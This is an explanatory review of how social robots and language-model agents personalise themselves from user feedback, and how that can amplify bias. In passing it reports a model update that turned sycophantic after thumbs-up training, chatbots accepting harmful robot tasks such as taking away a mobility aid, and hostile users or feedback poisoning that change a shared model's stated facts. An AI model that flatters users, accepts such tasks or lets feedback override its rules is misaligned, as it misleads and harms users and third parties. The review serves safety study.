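# Safety risks of robots and AI agents that personalise themselves from user feedback

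## How robots and agents learn from their users

Social robots and software agents personalise themselves by adjusting their behaviour to one person, based on what they have inferred about that person. A social robot is a physical machine that interacts with people through speech, gesture, gaze or touch, such as a tutor that paces a child's reading lesson or a companion that reminds an older person to take medication. An agent is a software system, now usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions for a user, such as writing code or handling email. Both can learn from ratings, corrections, facial reactions and stored conversations.

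A system that changes in response to its users can learn a prejudice from too little data or gradually come to favour whatever users approve of. A hostile user can also deliberately try to teach it something its operator does not want. How serious these risks are depends on what counts as feedback, where the system stores what it learns, whom the change affects and whether anyone can reverse it.

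### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, distinguish customisation, adaptation and personalisation by who starts a change in the robot's behaviour, how the change happens, and how far it extends. In customisation, the user starts the change by choosing a voice or setting how often notifications arrive, and the behaviour stays the same until the user changes the settings again. In adaptation, the robot responds to its surroundings, for example by turning to face whoever is speaking. It can do this without remembering anyone, and designers usually build such behaviour for an average user. In personalisation, the system also starts the change, but it uses a user model, a stored representation of one person's preferences, traits, abilities and habits, which it keeps revising.

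Real products mix all three, and Andriella and colleagues treat the terms as regions on a continuum. The distinction still matters for safety because it affects who knows what has changed. A user who picked the robot's voice knows why it sounds that way, but one whose robot has inferred that they tire easily may notice only that the exercises got shorter. How much a robot can learn depends on how long it spends with each user. A robot greeting visitors at a conference has a minute with each of them and can do little more than adapt, while a companion in the home for a year can build up a detailed user model.

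Designers accept the loss of transparency because personalisation tends to work. *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction*, a review by Yang, Vindolet and colleagues (2023), lists a reported benefit for nine of the ten robot systems in its main table, including larger learning gains, longer engagement and higher trust. The review found very little research on harms. For one of the nine systems, people who liked the personalised robot better also rated it worse on safety.

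Andriella and colleagues divide the life of a personalised robot into six phases: design, data collection, modelling, interaction, evaluation and end of life. During design, developers decide what the sensors may observe, which traits the software may infer and which behaviours may vary, so some risks are present before anyone uses the robot. During evaluation, the robot can check whether recent behaviour contradicts its user model, but it may not be able to detect an entrenched bias, so researchers have to look for that separately. End of life covers deleting data and learned models, and helping people who have grown attached to the robot.

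### What a system learns from

Andriella and colleagues divide the inputs into four groups: stable qualities, such as a person's first language; behaviours, such as a smile after praise or a daily routine; measures of how the person is doing at the task; and explicit feedback, which the user gives on purpose through ratings, corrections or instructions. Much of the behaviour serves as implicit feedback, which the system uses even though the user did not intend it as a message. From all these inputs, the software infers preferences (this person likes short explanations), profiles (age group, personality, typical distance from the robot) and habits (breakfast at eight). When it has little data, it may rely on assumptions about groups, and an early wrong guess can become entrenched in the user model.

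Implicit feedback is attractive because people produce it at no extra effort and a model can learn a great deal from it. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers play a game in which they described abstract shapes to a language model that could also see images, and the model had to pick the right ones out of ten. After each round, the original version of the model reread the conversations and labelled each selection by what the person wrote next ("good", "try again", a rephrased description), so nobody had to rate anything. The researchers then retrained the game-playing model on those labels. Over six rounds of about 330 live games each, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%.

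Ordinary chat logs have proved less useful as a source of feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used two large chat collections to test whether the content of users' reactions, beyond their positive or negative tone, could improve a model. It helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Part of the explanation may be what the user can see. The player's partner in the shape game knew the right answer and watched every selection. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small language model work for simulated users each day, then retrained it each night on the attempts that a second model judged successful from the users' reactions. In a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customers saw only the conversation, not the database behind it. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it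 selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In a shopping benchmark, where users could see the result, an earlier version of the judge mistook polite give-ups for success, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night of training on them. These experiments used simulated people and a text agent, but a reaction can't convey information the user lacks, and this should apply equally to a patient who thanks a care robot for a reminder without knowing whether it recorded the dose.

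### A taxi that learned from faces

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe a small, early robot-learning project in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They wanted a machine to learn a task from the facial reactions of people who were not trying to teach it. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi on an eight-by-eight grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay, in poker chips, rose and fell with these sums so that they would care how the taxi did. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

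The team used the video to train a neural network that estimates the probability of each of the three payoffs from facial-muscle and head movements over a short window. The network's input doesn't include the map or the taxi's moves, so it can be used in other tasks.

In the second stage the taxi does not know which object carries which payoff. Three objects and three payoffs allow six assignments, and the software holds a probability for each one. Write m for an assignment, q for the event (the taxi has just driven onto a certain object) and x for the observer's reaction. The update is Bayes' rule:

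P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m)

P(m) is the belief in assignment m before the event. P(q | x, m) measures how well the event fits the observed face if m is the true assignment. The software multiplies the two for each of the six assignments and rescales the results so they sum to one. The derivation assumes that a reaction without the event favours no assignment over another.

In an example with invented numbers, all six assignments start with a probability of 1/6. The taxi hits a parked car, the observer frowns, and the network gives a probability of 0.6 to the −5 payoff, 0.3 to −1 and 0.1 to +6. The two assignments that give the parked car −5 each rise to 0.30, the two that give it −1 each drop to 0.15, and the two that give it +6 each drop to 0.05. Then the taxi picks up a passenger, the observer nods, and the network gives 0.7 to +6, 0.2 to −1 and 0.1 to −5. After rescaling, the correct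 assignment has a probability of about 52%, and the next most probable has 26%. The taxi follows whichever assignment is currently most probable, so the observer's two reactions have already changed where it drives.

Cui and colleagues tried this live with ten new observers, one episode each. The taxi earned more than a random policy would have in nine sessions, and the assignments that lead to optimal driving ended up the most probable in seven. But the belief settled with much certainty on assignments that put passengers first in only three. The test was informal because of the pandemic. They recruited unpaid friends, ran the sessions in their own homes and left out the practice drive that the first group had. They suspected that these shortcuts made the results worse. The test is a fair proof of concept. The network also carried over to a real robot arm sorting cans, where its ranking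 of eight movements agreed reasonably well with the true one (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The project found that smiles, which made up a large share of the gestures the team annotated, were not strongly associated with either good or bad events. Several earlier systems had counted a smile as approval. When six of the researchers watched the recordings and tried to rank the payoffs themselves, only one did significantly better than chance.

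Cui and colleagues named three ways their method could do harm if misused. A network trained on some people's faces may misread people who are poorly represented in the training data. Someone could record people's reactions without consent, for example to political messages, and use them to infer beliefs or make persuasion more effective. And a person who knows that the machine adapts to faces can fake expressions. They give the example of a hospital robot learning to move through busy walkways without getting in the way. One person's deliberate reactions could make it behave worse for everyone else.

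### Where the learning is stored

What happens in the hospital example depends on where the system stores what it learns. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) distinguishes two ways of learning from feedback, which are changing a model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) and storing entries in a memory outside them. For safety, it helps to group updates by whom they affect, which gives three stores: the shared model, the user model and personal memory.

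The shared model is the one set of learned parameters that serves all users, so a change to it affects everyone, including people who never gave any feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains its coding agent and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of real use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs its tests before the release.

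No single user can undo such a change, but the operator can by restoring an earlier version, which also discards anything useful learned in the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such reversal. On Friday 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to its GPT‑4o model that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward. The model became noticeably more sycophantic (inclined to agree and flatter at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests). On Sunday night, staff changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

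A user model affects one person, or anyone the system mistakes for that person. Resetting it is easy in principle. The taxi, for example, would return the probability of each assignment to 1/6. Correcting it is harder because that person usually cannot read it. Andriella and colleagues favour selective forgetting, in which old inferences fade unless new behaviour supports them, so that the robot stops relying on outdated inferences when the person changes.

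Kongsilp's nightly learner falls between the first two stores. Its base model never changes, and everything it learns goes into an adapter, a small set of extra parameters on the device. Removing the adapter would restore the original model at once, but nobody can inspect the adapter and delete a single bad lesson.

Personal memory is text or records about one user that an agent stores and consults in later sessions. It is the easiest of the stores to inspect, but deleting information from it is harder than it looks. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes memory as a list of topics that users can read, edit and delete one at a time. Users can also pause memory, which keeps the entries but stops their use, or reset it, which permanently erases them all. Deleting a conversation does not delete the memory entries that came from it.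 Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat may leave behind a separate saved memory, and the option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact without deleting its source.

Information saved in a system's memory can also end up in the model itself. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to train its models unless the user switches that off. Deleting a memory later removes the saved text but does not change a model that has already trained on it.

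### Preference tuning from thumbs

Developers can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to change a shared model through preference tuning, which retrains it to make responses people rated well more likely and those they rated badly less likely. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta using the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's reply, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model but needs pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which was better.

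Product users rarely compare answers. They see one, and sometimes they click. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, for exactly that kind of data. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists who showed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. For a question x and an answer y:

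- r(x, y) = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]
- z₀ = KL( π ‖ π_ref )
- v(x, y) = λ_D · σ( β (r − z₀) ) for a thumbs-up
- v(x, y) = λ_U · σ( β (z₀ − r) ) for a thumbs-down
- Loss = the average of λ_y − v(x, y) over all votes

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is a frozen copy made before training. The quantity r measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has drifted overall from the frozen copy, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly it flattens out. The weights on upvotes and downvotes are λ_D and λ_U, and λ_y is whichever weight applies. When both weights are 1, the loss for a single vote is 1 − σ(fβ(r − z₀)), where f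 is +1 or −1. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) uses this form.

The loss falls when training makes upvoted answers more likely, and downvoted ones less likely, by more than the model has drifted in general. With β = 0.1 and both weights set to 1, each vote starts with a loss of 0.5, because r and z₀ are both zero. If training raises r to 10 for an upvoted answer while z₀ stays near zero, the loss falls to about 0.27. For a downvoted answer, the same change would raise it to about 0.73. But if a general shift in the model also raises z₀ to 10, the loss returns to 0.5. To reduce the loss, training therefore has to pick out what distinguishes the answers people liked.

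Two properties of this loss affect safety. First, votes that lie very far from what the model already does have almost no effect, because σ is flat at both ends. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this gives some protection against mislabelled feedback, but acknowledge that it can also make the model ignore lessons that are hard but necessary. Second, the weights on upvotes and downvotes are a policy choice. They generally recommend that upvotes count in total for 1 to 1.5 times as much as downvotes, and suggest giving downvotes more weight where avoiding bad output matters more, as in preventing toxic language.

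KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and with one 7-billion-parameter model it still did so after the researchers discarded 90% of the positive examples. Most of their "votes" came from splitting annotators' paired comparisons into a good half and a bad half, which gives tidier data than clicks from the public. All of the models produced text, so the results don't show how the loss would behave on a robot's movements. Hillel and colleagues showed that preference tuning can change what a shared model states as fact, as well as its manners.

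### Where ethical constraints sit

An ethical constraint is a rule about what a system must not do or say, no matter which user asks. For example, Anthropic's memory feature never saves government ID numbers or immigration status, even if the user asks it to. Developers can put such rules in several places, and user feedback affects them differently depending on where they are.

Developers can train a rule into the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes how the company starts from the principles in its Model Spec and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down to teach models how to apply them. The rule is then stored in the same parameters that preference tuning adjusts, so repeated feedback that rewards something else can weaken it without anyone deciding to remove it. Han and colleagues noticed this tension in their data, where users seldom sent a heart to a refusal, even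 an appropriate one.

Developers can write a safety rule into the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. These instructions can be changed quickly, as OpenAI did with its Sunday-night stopgap, and retraining the model does not change their wording. But the model reads them together with the user's messages and any stored memories about the user, so the rule works only to the extent that the model prioritises it over the rest.

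Developers can also enforce a safety rule in separate software that user feedback does not alter, such as an output filter or, in a robot, a force limit in the motor controller. Kongsilp applied the same idea to the learning process by freezing the network that evaluated users' reactions, so that the learner could not change how it was evaluated. The weakness of this approach is its limited coverage, since a motor controller can cap the force of a grip but cannot detect whether a remark is demeaning.

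### What a body adds

Most of the learning experiments above used text or a screen. Andriella and colleagues collected evidence on the effects of a robot's physical presence. A review of 65 studies found that people viewed physically embodied agents more favourably than virtual ones, and could perform better at a task with them. In one tutoring study, pupils learned more from a personalised robot that was physically present than from the same tutoring by voice or on a screen.

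Studies disagree on whether people trust robots more than other devices. In healthcare settings, people trusted a robot more than a tablet and followed its instructions more. Another study found no difference in trust between a robot and its on-screen version, though trust in the robot grew over later sessions. A third found no difference in trust between a robot and a smart speaker, but people were more willing to keep using the robot after the system had failed. If this holds generally, people may keep using a robot that has learned something wrong for longer than they would use a faulty app.

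Andriella and colleagues raise two plausible possibilities, that a robot's body makes personalised behaviour harder to overlook and that it makes people readier to see intention or care behind that behaviour. Other differences don't depend on how people perceive the robot. A mobile robot carries its cameras and microphones through the home, so it collects data for the user model that a chat interface would not. It also acts on what it infers by moving, so the user model can affect how close it comes to a person, how fast, and when.

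## How personalisation amplifies social bias

When a robot meets a new user (a "cold start"), it may have to rely mainly on assumptions about people of the same age, gender, language or diagnosis, which is one way stereotypes can enter a user model.

The robot's first guess about a user matters so much because the robot acts on it, and those actions affect which situations the person faces and therefore what evidence the robot can collect. The person responds to how they are treated, and the robot revises its user model to fit the response. If the guess was wrong, the behaviour that would correct it may never occur. When the operator also retrains a shared model on everyone's feedback, the distorted feedback helps set the starting assumptions for new users.

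### Stereotypes and confirmation

Andriella and colleagues separate two problems in this loop. In stereotype reinforcement, the system uses a social category such as gender, culture or disability to predict what one person wants or can do. In confirmation bias, which doesn't require a social category, the system gives more weight to behaviour that fits its current estimate of the person than to behaviour that doesn't, or never gives the person an occasion to behave differently. A companion robot would have this problem if it heard its owner enjoy one conversation about football and then talked about little else, even if it knew nothing about the owner's age or sex.

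The two problems often occur together, with a stereotype supplying the first estimate and confirmation bias keeping it in place. An example with invented numbers shows how much each contributes. Sam and Robin both succeed at hard arithmetic tasks 60% of the time. Their tutoring robot doesn't know this. It keeps an estimate of each child's success rate on hard tasks, and it offers hard tasks only while that estimate is at least 0.5. The estimate comes from a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which works as if the robot had already watched the child succeed a times and fail b times:

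estimate = a / (a + b)

Each real success on a hard task adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. Sam starts at Beta(6, 4) and Robin at Beta(4, 6) because of older data about the groups the children belong to, so their starting estimates are 0.6 and 0.4.

The robot's estimate for Robin is below the threshold, so it offers Robin only easy tasks. Results on easy tasks don't enter the estimate, so it will still be 0.4 after Robin has done a thousand of them. Sam gets hard tasks from the first day. The children are equally able, but a difference of 0.2 between their estimates has led the robot to treat them almost entirely differently.

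Sam is at some risk too. If Sam's failures ever outnumber the successes by three, the estimate falls below 0.5, the robot stops assigning hard tasks, and the estimate can never recover. For a child who succeeds 60% of the time, the chance of this happening is (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%. The robot can therefore discover that it has overestimated a child, but not that it has underestimated one.

Removing the group data would not be enough. Suppose every child starts at Beta(5, 5), an estimate of 0.5. The robot gives every child hard tasks at first, but stops permanently once a child's failures outnumber their successes. With a 60% success rate, this eventually happens to two in three children. The robot would treat the groups alike but wrongly hold back most of the children in both.

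To correct its estimate of Robin, the robot needs evidence that doesn't depend on that estimate. If it makes one task in ten hard regardless, Robin will get ten hard tasks in 100 and succeed at six of them on average. This brings the expected estimate to (4 + 6) / (10 + 10), or 0.5, the level at which the robot routinely offers hard tasks. Andriella and colleagues recommend this kind of exploration, but it means Robin works through 90 easy tasks that Sam could skip.

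The example assumes that ability stays fixed, but a child who practises only easy arithmetic may fall behind at hard arithmetic. After a year Robin might succeed only 40% of the time, and the original estimate would have become correct. Andriella and colleagues describe this effect more generally: people adapt to how a robot treats them, so a robot that keeps simplifying tasks or avoiding disagreement can produce the behaviour that its user model predicted.

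### Why the robot's own scores look good

Developers would normally check a user model by comparing its predictions with what the person does. Robin's robot can only make this comparison on easy tasks, where its predictions are probably accurate. Its mistake is about hard tasks, which never take place, so the mistake doesn't lower the model's measured accuracy. If Robin's ability does fall to 40%, the estimate would be accurate even on a special test with hard tasks.

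Andriella and colleagues call bias the clearest case of a system's self-evaluation failing by design. The system predicts its user well and becomes more confident, so its metrics "register entrenchment as improvement". Measures of engagement may also miss the bias, since a child who gets everything right may well enjoy the lessons. To find it, researchers have to measure things the robot isn't designed to maximise, such as whether it gives different groups different tasks, or how wide a range of behaviour the user model still allows for.

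The harm from the error depends on the length and purpose of the relationship. In a brief encounter, such as a museum visit, a person may get a worse explanation than someone else and then leave. In tutoring or rehabilitation, months of tasks that are too easy can change a person's abilities. A companion robot at home could gradually narrow the topics and routines it offers, and Andriella and colleagues think the user might come to accept the robot's model of them as a description of who they are. They also point out that an operator might archive one person's user model and load it for somebody else, or make it part of the default settings, so that the new user inherits assumptions nobody has checked against them.

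The analysis is conceptual, and the part of the loop in which a robot's own choices limit what it can learn is an inference from reasoning and from similar effects in recommender systems, such as filter bubbles. Experiments support other parts of the loop, though most of them used language models choosing actions for hypothetical robots.

### What language models assume about groups

The text used to train language models contains many assumptions about social groups, so a robot that uses such a model to choose its actions can acquire them without anyone programming them in. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, measured these assumptions in two models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B. They wrote prompts for 16 robot tasks and inserted descriptions of people, such as "a blind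 person" or "a Nigerian person". In one prompt, an office cleaning robot has to predict whether a person's room is clean, acceptable or dirty. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, which some robot planners use to choose an action.

GPT-3.5 assigned low trust as a work partner to blind, mute and paralysed people. When it had to choose someone to carry a heavy box, its probability of choosing a non-disabled person was on average 0.98 higher than its probability of choosing a disabled person. This difference hardly depended on whether the disability would affect lifting. The difference was 0.67 for cooking dinner. Mistral 7B gave Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people a probability of at least 0.7 of being a high security risk.

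Some results can't reflect any fact about a group. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room for a "gypsy" person but not for a "Romani" person, although the two words refer to the same people. It also predicted a dirty room for a white man with ADHD but not for a Black man with ADHD.

The bias sometimes favoured disadvantaged people. As rescue robots, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B both tended to give low priority to socially dominant groups, such as white and able-bodied people. When choosing whom to ask for help with chores, Mistral 7B preferred disabled people on average, while GPT-3.5 preferred non-disabled people. Because the direction of the bias changes with the model, the task and the wording, a developer can't correct it with one adjustment that favours disadvantaged groups.

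More detailed descriptions sometimes produced worse results. "Trans man" led to an association with dirty rooms that "man" did not, and "Iraqi" drew harmful answers more often than "Middle-Eastern". Azeem and colleagues call this a paradox of inclusion. It is a problem for personalisation because user models are meant to hold specific details about people, so letting people describe themselves accurately may expose them to more prejudice.

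The tests were limited because no robot moved and the models had to pick from a short list that didn't include "ask the person" or "I can't tell". Some answers that the researchers counted as harmful are also debatable. GPT-3.5 predicted that an autistic person would want the robot to keep its distance, which could insult one autistic person and suit another. In *From Learning to Relearning*, Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) accept that treating groups differently can sometimes be fair, because ignoring a difference can also put people at a disadvantage. That is a good reason to tell a robot that someone uses a wheelchair, but hardly a reason to let it guess how clean their room is.

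In a second set of tests, Azeem and colleagues gave four chatbots available in December 2023 a list of 31 harmful robot tasks and asked whether each was acceptable. HuggingChat accepted ten, ChatGPT eight, Google's Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. The researchers asked each chatbot this question only once, so the ranking is rough. The only task all four accepted was taking away a person's mobility aid without permission, which would harm disabled people.

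All of these models are long out of date. Among the newer tests, *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) comes closest to physical danger. It has language models decide whether a car should stop for a pedestrian, and varies only the pedestrian's description. Most models stopped almost every time, but Qwen-3 had a median stopping rate of about 70%, and stopped only 10% of the time for pedestrians described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped 95% of the time for "paralysed" and at least 99.6% of the time for every other disability description. The word may have led the models to assume that the person wouldn't step into the road. Even if the cause is a poor inference and not hostility, the car still fails to stop for the pedestrian.

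The wide difference between the models is encouraging because it shows that strong bias isn't inevitable in this kind of task. It also means a result for one model is weak evidence about another. Qwen-3 and Llama-3.1 are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

Bias can also affect route planning. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) had a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, choose a robot's path through a mapped indoor area. The request included personal details irrelevant to the route, such as "Tom, 25 years old, Asian", and the paper reports that these details could make the model's choice unfair. Like the pedestrian test, this one examined the instructions a model would give a machine.

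Azeem and colleagues cite an earlier audit, also led by Hundt, of an existing robot algorithm that matches pictures with words. The algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of other people, and it chose women as "doctors" less often than men. This is some evidence for the first link of the loop, in which a robot's software begins with unequal assumptions. The audit doesn't show what would happen to those assumptions after months with one user.

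### When the system remembers who someone is

The researchers in these tests told the model which group a person belonged to, but a personalised system may infer this itself. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) uses the term implicit personalisation for cases where a language model infers a user's background from hints in their messages and changes its answers to match. It cites earlier studies in which the changed answers followed stereotypes about race, disability, income, gender and age. A user who never mentioned these traits would have no reason to suspect that they affected the answer.

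A stored profile makes the effect easier to measure, because researchers can add, remove or swap it. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with 15 language models and a standard test of emotional understanding. In a typical question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he is getting a promotion, and the model must choose whether he is most likely to feel pride, relief, joy, hope or guilt. The right answer is joy, regardless of who is asking. Nine people checked all the questions beforehand, and the researchers removed those whose answers might reasonably vary with a person's background.

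They then put a description of the user into the model's standing instructions, as a memory feature might. They used 30 profiles, each in an advantaged version with money and good connections and a disadvantaged version with fewer of both. Adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. In seven models, the scores for advantaged and disadvantaged users also differed significantly from each other:

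| Model | Correct with no profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8% | 64.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Six of the seven models did better for the advantaged user, by a modest 1 to 5 percentage points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two older Llama models, adding any profile at all also lowered performance, by several times the gap between the profiles. Much of the loss came from the models using personal details where they were irrelevant, as their written reasoning often showed.

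Fang and colleagues also tested 81 profiles covering every combination of gender, age, religion and ethnicity, to separate the effects of each trait. The direction of the bias again depended on the model. DeepSeek-R1 did better for Christian users than for Muslim ones, while the small model Qwen3 4B did much better for Muslim and non-binary users. When the task was to give the user advice rather than recognise emotions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave women and non-binary people worse recommendations than men. The study tested fixed profiles once, so it shows that a user model can cause unequal treatment, but not that the inequality grows over time.

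Bias can grow when a system adds its own guesses to what it stores about a user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this memory bias. For example, an agent guesses once that a person is "likely low income", stores the guess, and uses it in every later conversation. The agent then treats the guess as a fact, but no official record contains it, so a request to correct one's records wouldn't reach it.

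In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied bias by connecting six language models to three kinds of memory system and simulating 100 exchanges with a user. Each exchange contained an ordinary exam question that the model could answer. In some, another language model had put the question inside a prejudiced story, in which the simulated user might blame a group for a setback at work, express patronising concern for it, or present a stereotype as a statistic. The agent saved every exchange.

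After every 20 exchanges, the researchers paused the conversation and tested the agent on decisions about other people. The full set contains 3,776 scenarios, such as predicting salaries for job candidates who differ only in race. The agent could consult its memory during the test but couldn't add to it, so the test didn't contaminate the results. Bias increased as the conversations went on, and prejudiced remarks about one kind of group also affected decisions about unrelated kinds. A standing instruction to be fair reduced bias only slightly and briefly, while labelling biased material as the agent saved it cut the accumulation of bias by more than half.

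This is the clearest evidence that bias can build up in a personalised system over time. But the researchers supplied the prejudice themselves, at a rate they controlled, so the experiment shows how memory affects an agent with a prejudiced user. An agent with a fair-minded user might not drift in the same way. Unlike in the tutoring example, the bias harms third parties whom the user's agent evaluates, such as a carer or a visitor in a home.

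Memory can support confirmation bias without any reference to a social group. *MemBubble* (2026) tests this with 1,000 cases built from real conversations between people and assistants. Agents gave less varied responses when they used stored preferences, and simple changes to how they generated responses did not remove the difference. Users may want less variety in film recommendations, but it is more worrying when they ask for advice, because they don't see the options that the memory has filtered out.

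### Bias from pooled feedback

The bias described so far comes from training text or from a single user's history. When an operator retrains a shared model on everyone's feedback, the number of people in each group also matters. Suppose a hospital robot hands out supplies, and 90 of its 100 users like it to come close. The other ten use wheelchairs and need it to keep back so that they can turn. If the model can't tell the users apart, coming close earns 90% approval and keeping back earns 10%. Training will make the robot come close to everybody, so the wheelchair users will never get the room they need, even though they are a tenth of the users.

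A user model could fix this by recording that a particular person needs more room. But a new user starts from the shared default, and people the robot serves badly may avoid it and stop giving feedback. If all ten wheelchair users stopped using the robot, its approval rate would rise to 100%. This arithmetic is not evidence of how often retraining makes real robots ignore a minority.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured a related effect in a laboratory task that did not involve a robot. Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and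 tested it on 300 new groups, again evenly divided. It answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

When the researchers trained the network on correct answers, it was right 96% of the time and showed almost no bias. When they changed a few of those answers to add a 3-percentage-point lean towards sadness, the network also leaned 3 points towards sadness. But when they trained it on random answers with the same 3-point lean, it called every group sad. Random answers have nothing to do with the faces, so the network could match them best by always giving the more common answer. The participants' real answers were right only 63% of the time, and training on them similarly favoured the majority answer.

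If this carries over to robots, a slight majority preference would have the most influence where feedback is hardest to interpret. That would be bad for people whose reactions a system reads poorly, and there is evidence that robots' sensors work less well for some people. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which person detectors, a component of social robots, were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A robot can't learn from someone it doesn't detect, and it may bump into them. Andriella and colleagues warn that developers often treat such components as neutral and look for bias only in the decisions that follow.

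If the network in the taxi that learned from faces cannot interpret a person's expressions, it will rate every payoff as about equally likely. The taxi's estimates will then stay the same, and the person will have no influence on where it drives. The result is worse if the network regularly mistakes the person's frustrated smile for a satisfied one, because each reaction then moves the taxi further from what they want. Cui and colleagues suggest that training the network on each user's own reactions could guard against such misreading. Personalisation can therefore also reduce bias, if the system has a reliable way to find out what the person's expressions mean.

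Robots can learn prejudice from bystanders too. Hurtado and colleagues consider robots that learn to move through public places by imitating pedestrians. If people in the training data avoid members of some group, a robot that follows this local custom will avoid them too. The researchers note that such robots usually can't update themselves after deployment if they start to discriminate, and they propose a relearning stage to correct this. They support their argument with case studies but don't measure the effect in a working robot.

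### Bias passed back to people

People also learn from the systems they use. After training their network, Glickman and Sharot had 50 new participants work with it. The participants first judged groups of faces on their own and called 49.9% of them "more sad". Then, in each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and had the chance to change their own. Their first answers shifted towards the network's bias, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before the network's answer appeared, so they had learned to see the faces as sadder rather than copying the network.

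Another 50 people did the same task with answers from human partners, and their judgements didn't change significantly. People switched their answer 33% of the time when the network disagreed with them and 11% of the time when a human partner did. The comparison isn't quite even, because the human partners were less biased than the network to begin with, answering "more sad" about 55% of the time. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more groups with false labels. People who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person ended up answering "more sad" 55.3% of the time, and people who saw human answers but thought they came from an AI ended up at 54.6%. Both the stronger bias in the network's answers and the belief that they came from an AI seem to have contributed to the network's influence.

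In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a set of moving dots was moving to the right, working alongside three simple algorithms in turn. One algorithm overestimated the percentage by 25 points on average. After working with it, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 points at the start. In a follow-up with 50 people who worked only with the biased algorithm, the error reached 5 points. Participants took on a fairly small part of the bias, but they were poor at noticing it. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them much more than the biased one, when the two had influenced them equally.

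The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error on the task from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A robot that judges people fairly might likewise make its users fairer.

To test a social stereotype, the researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the images showed white men. Participants looked at six portraits at a time and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was moderate (a standardised effect of 0.46, where 0.5 is conventionally medium).

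Glickman and Sharot tested 1,401 people, including those in supplementary studies, and their controls make the effect hard to dismiss. It's less clear how far it would go in practice. They didn't retrain the network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so they showed one pass through the feedback loop, not the growth over repeated passes that they warn about. They also didn't test how long the effect lasts. Everyone in a given condition worked with the same kind of biased system at a screen, whereas a personalised robot would adjust to each person and might reinforce a different bias in each.

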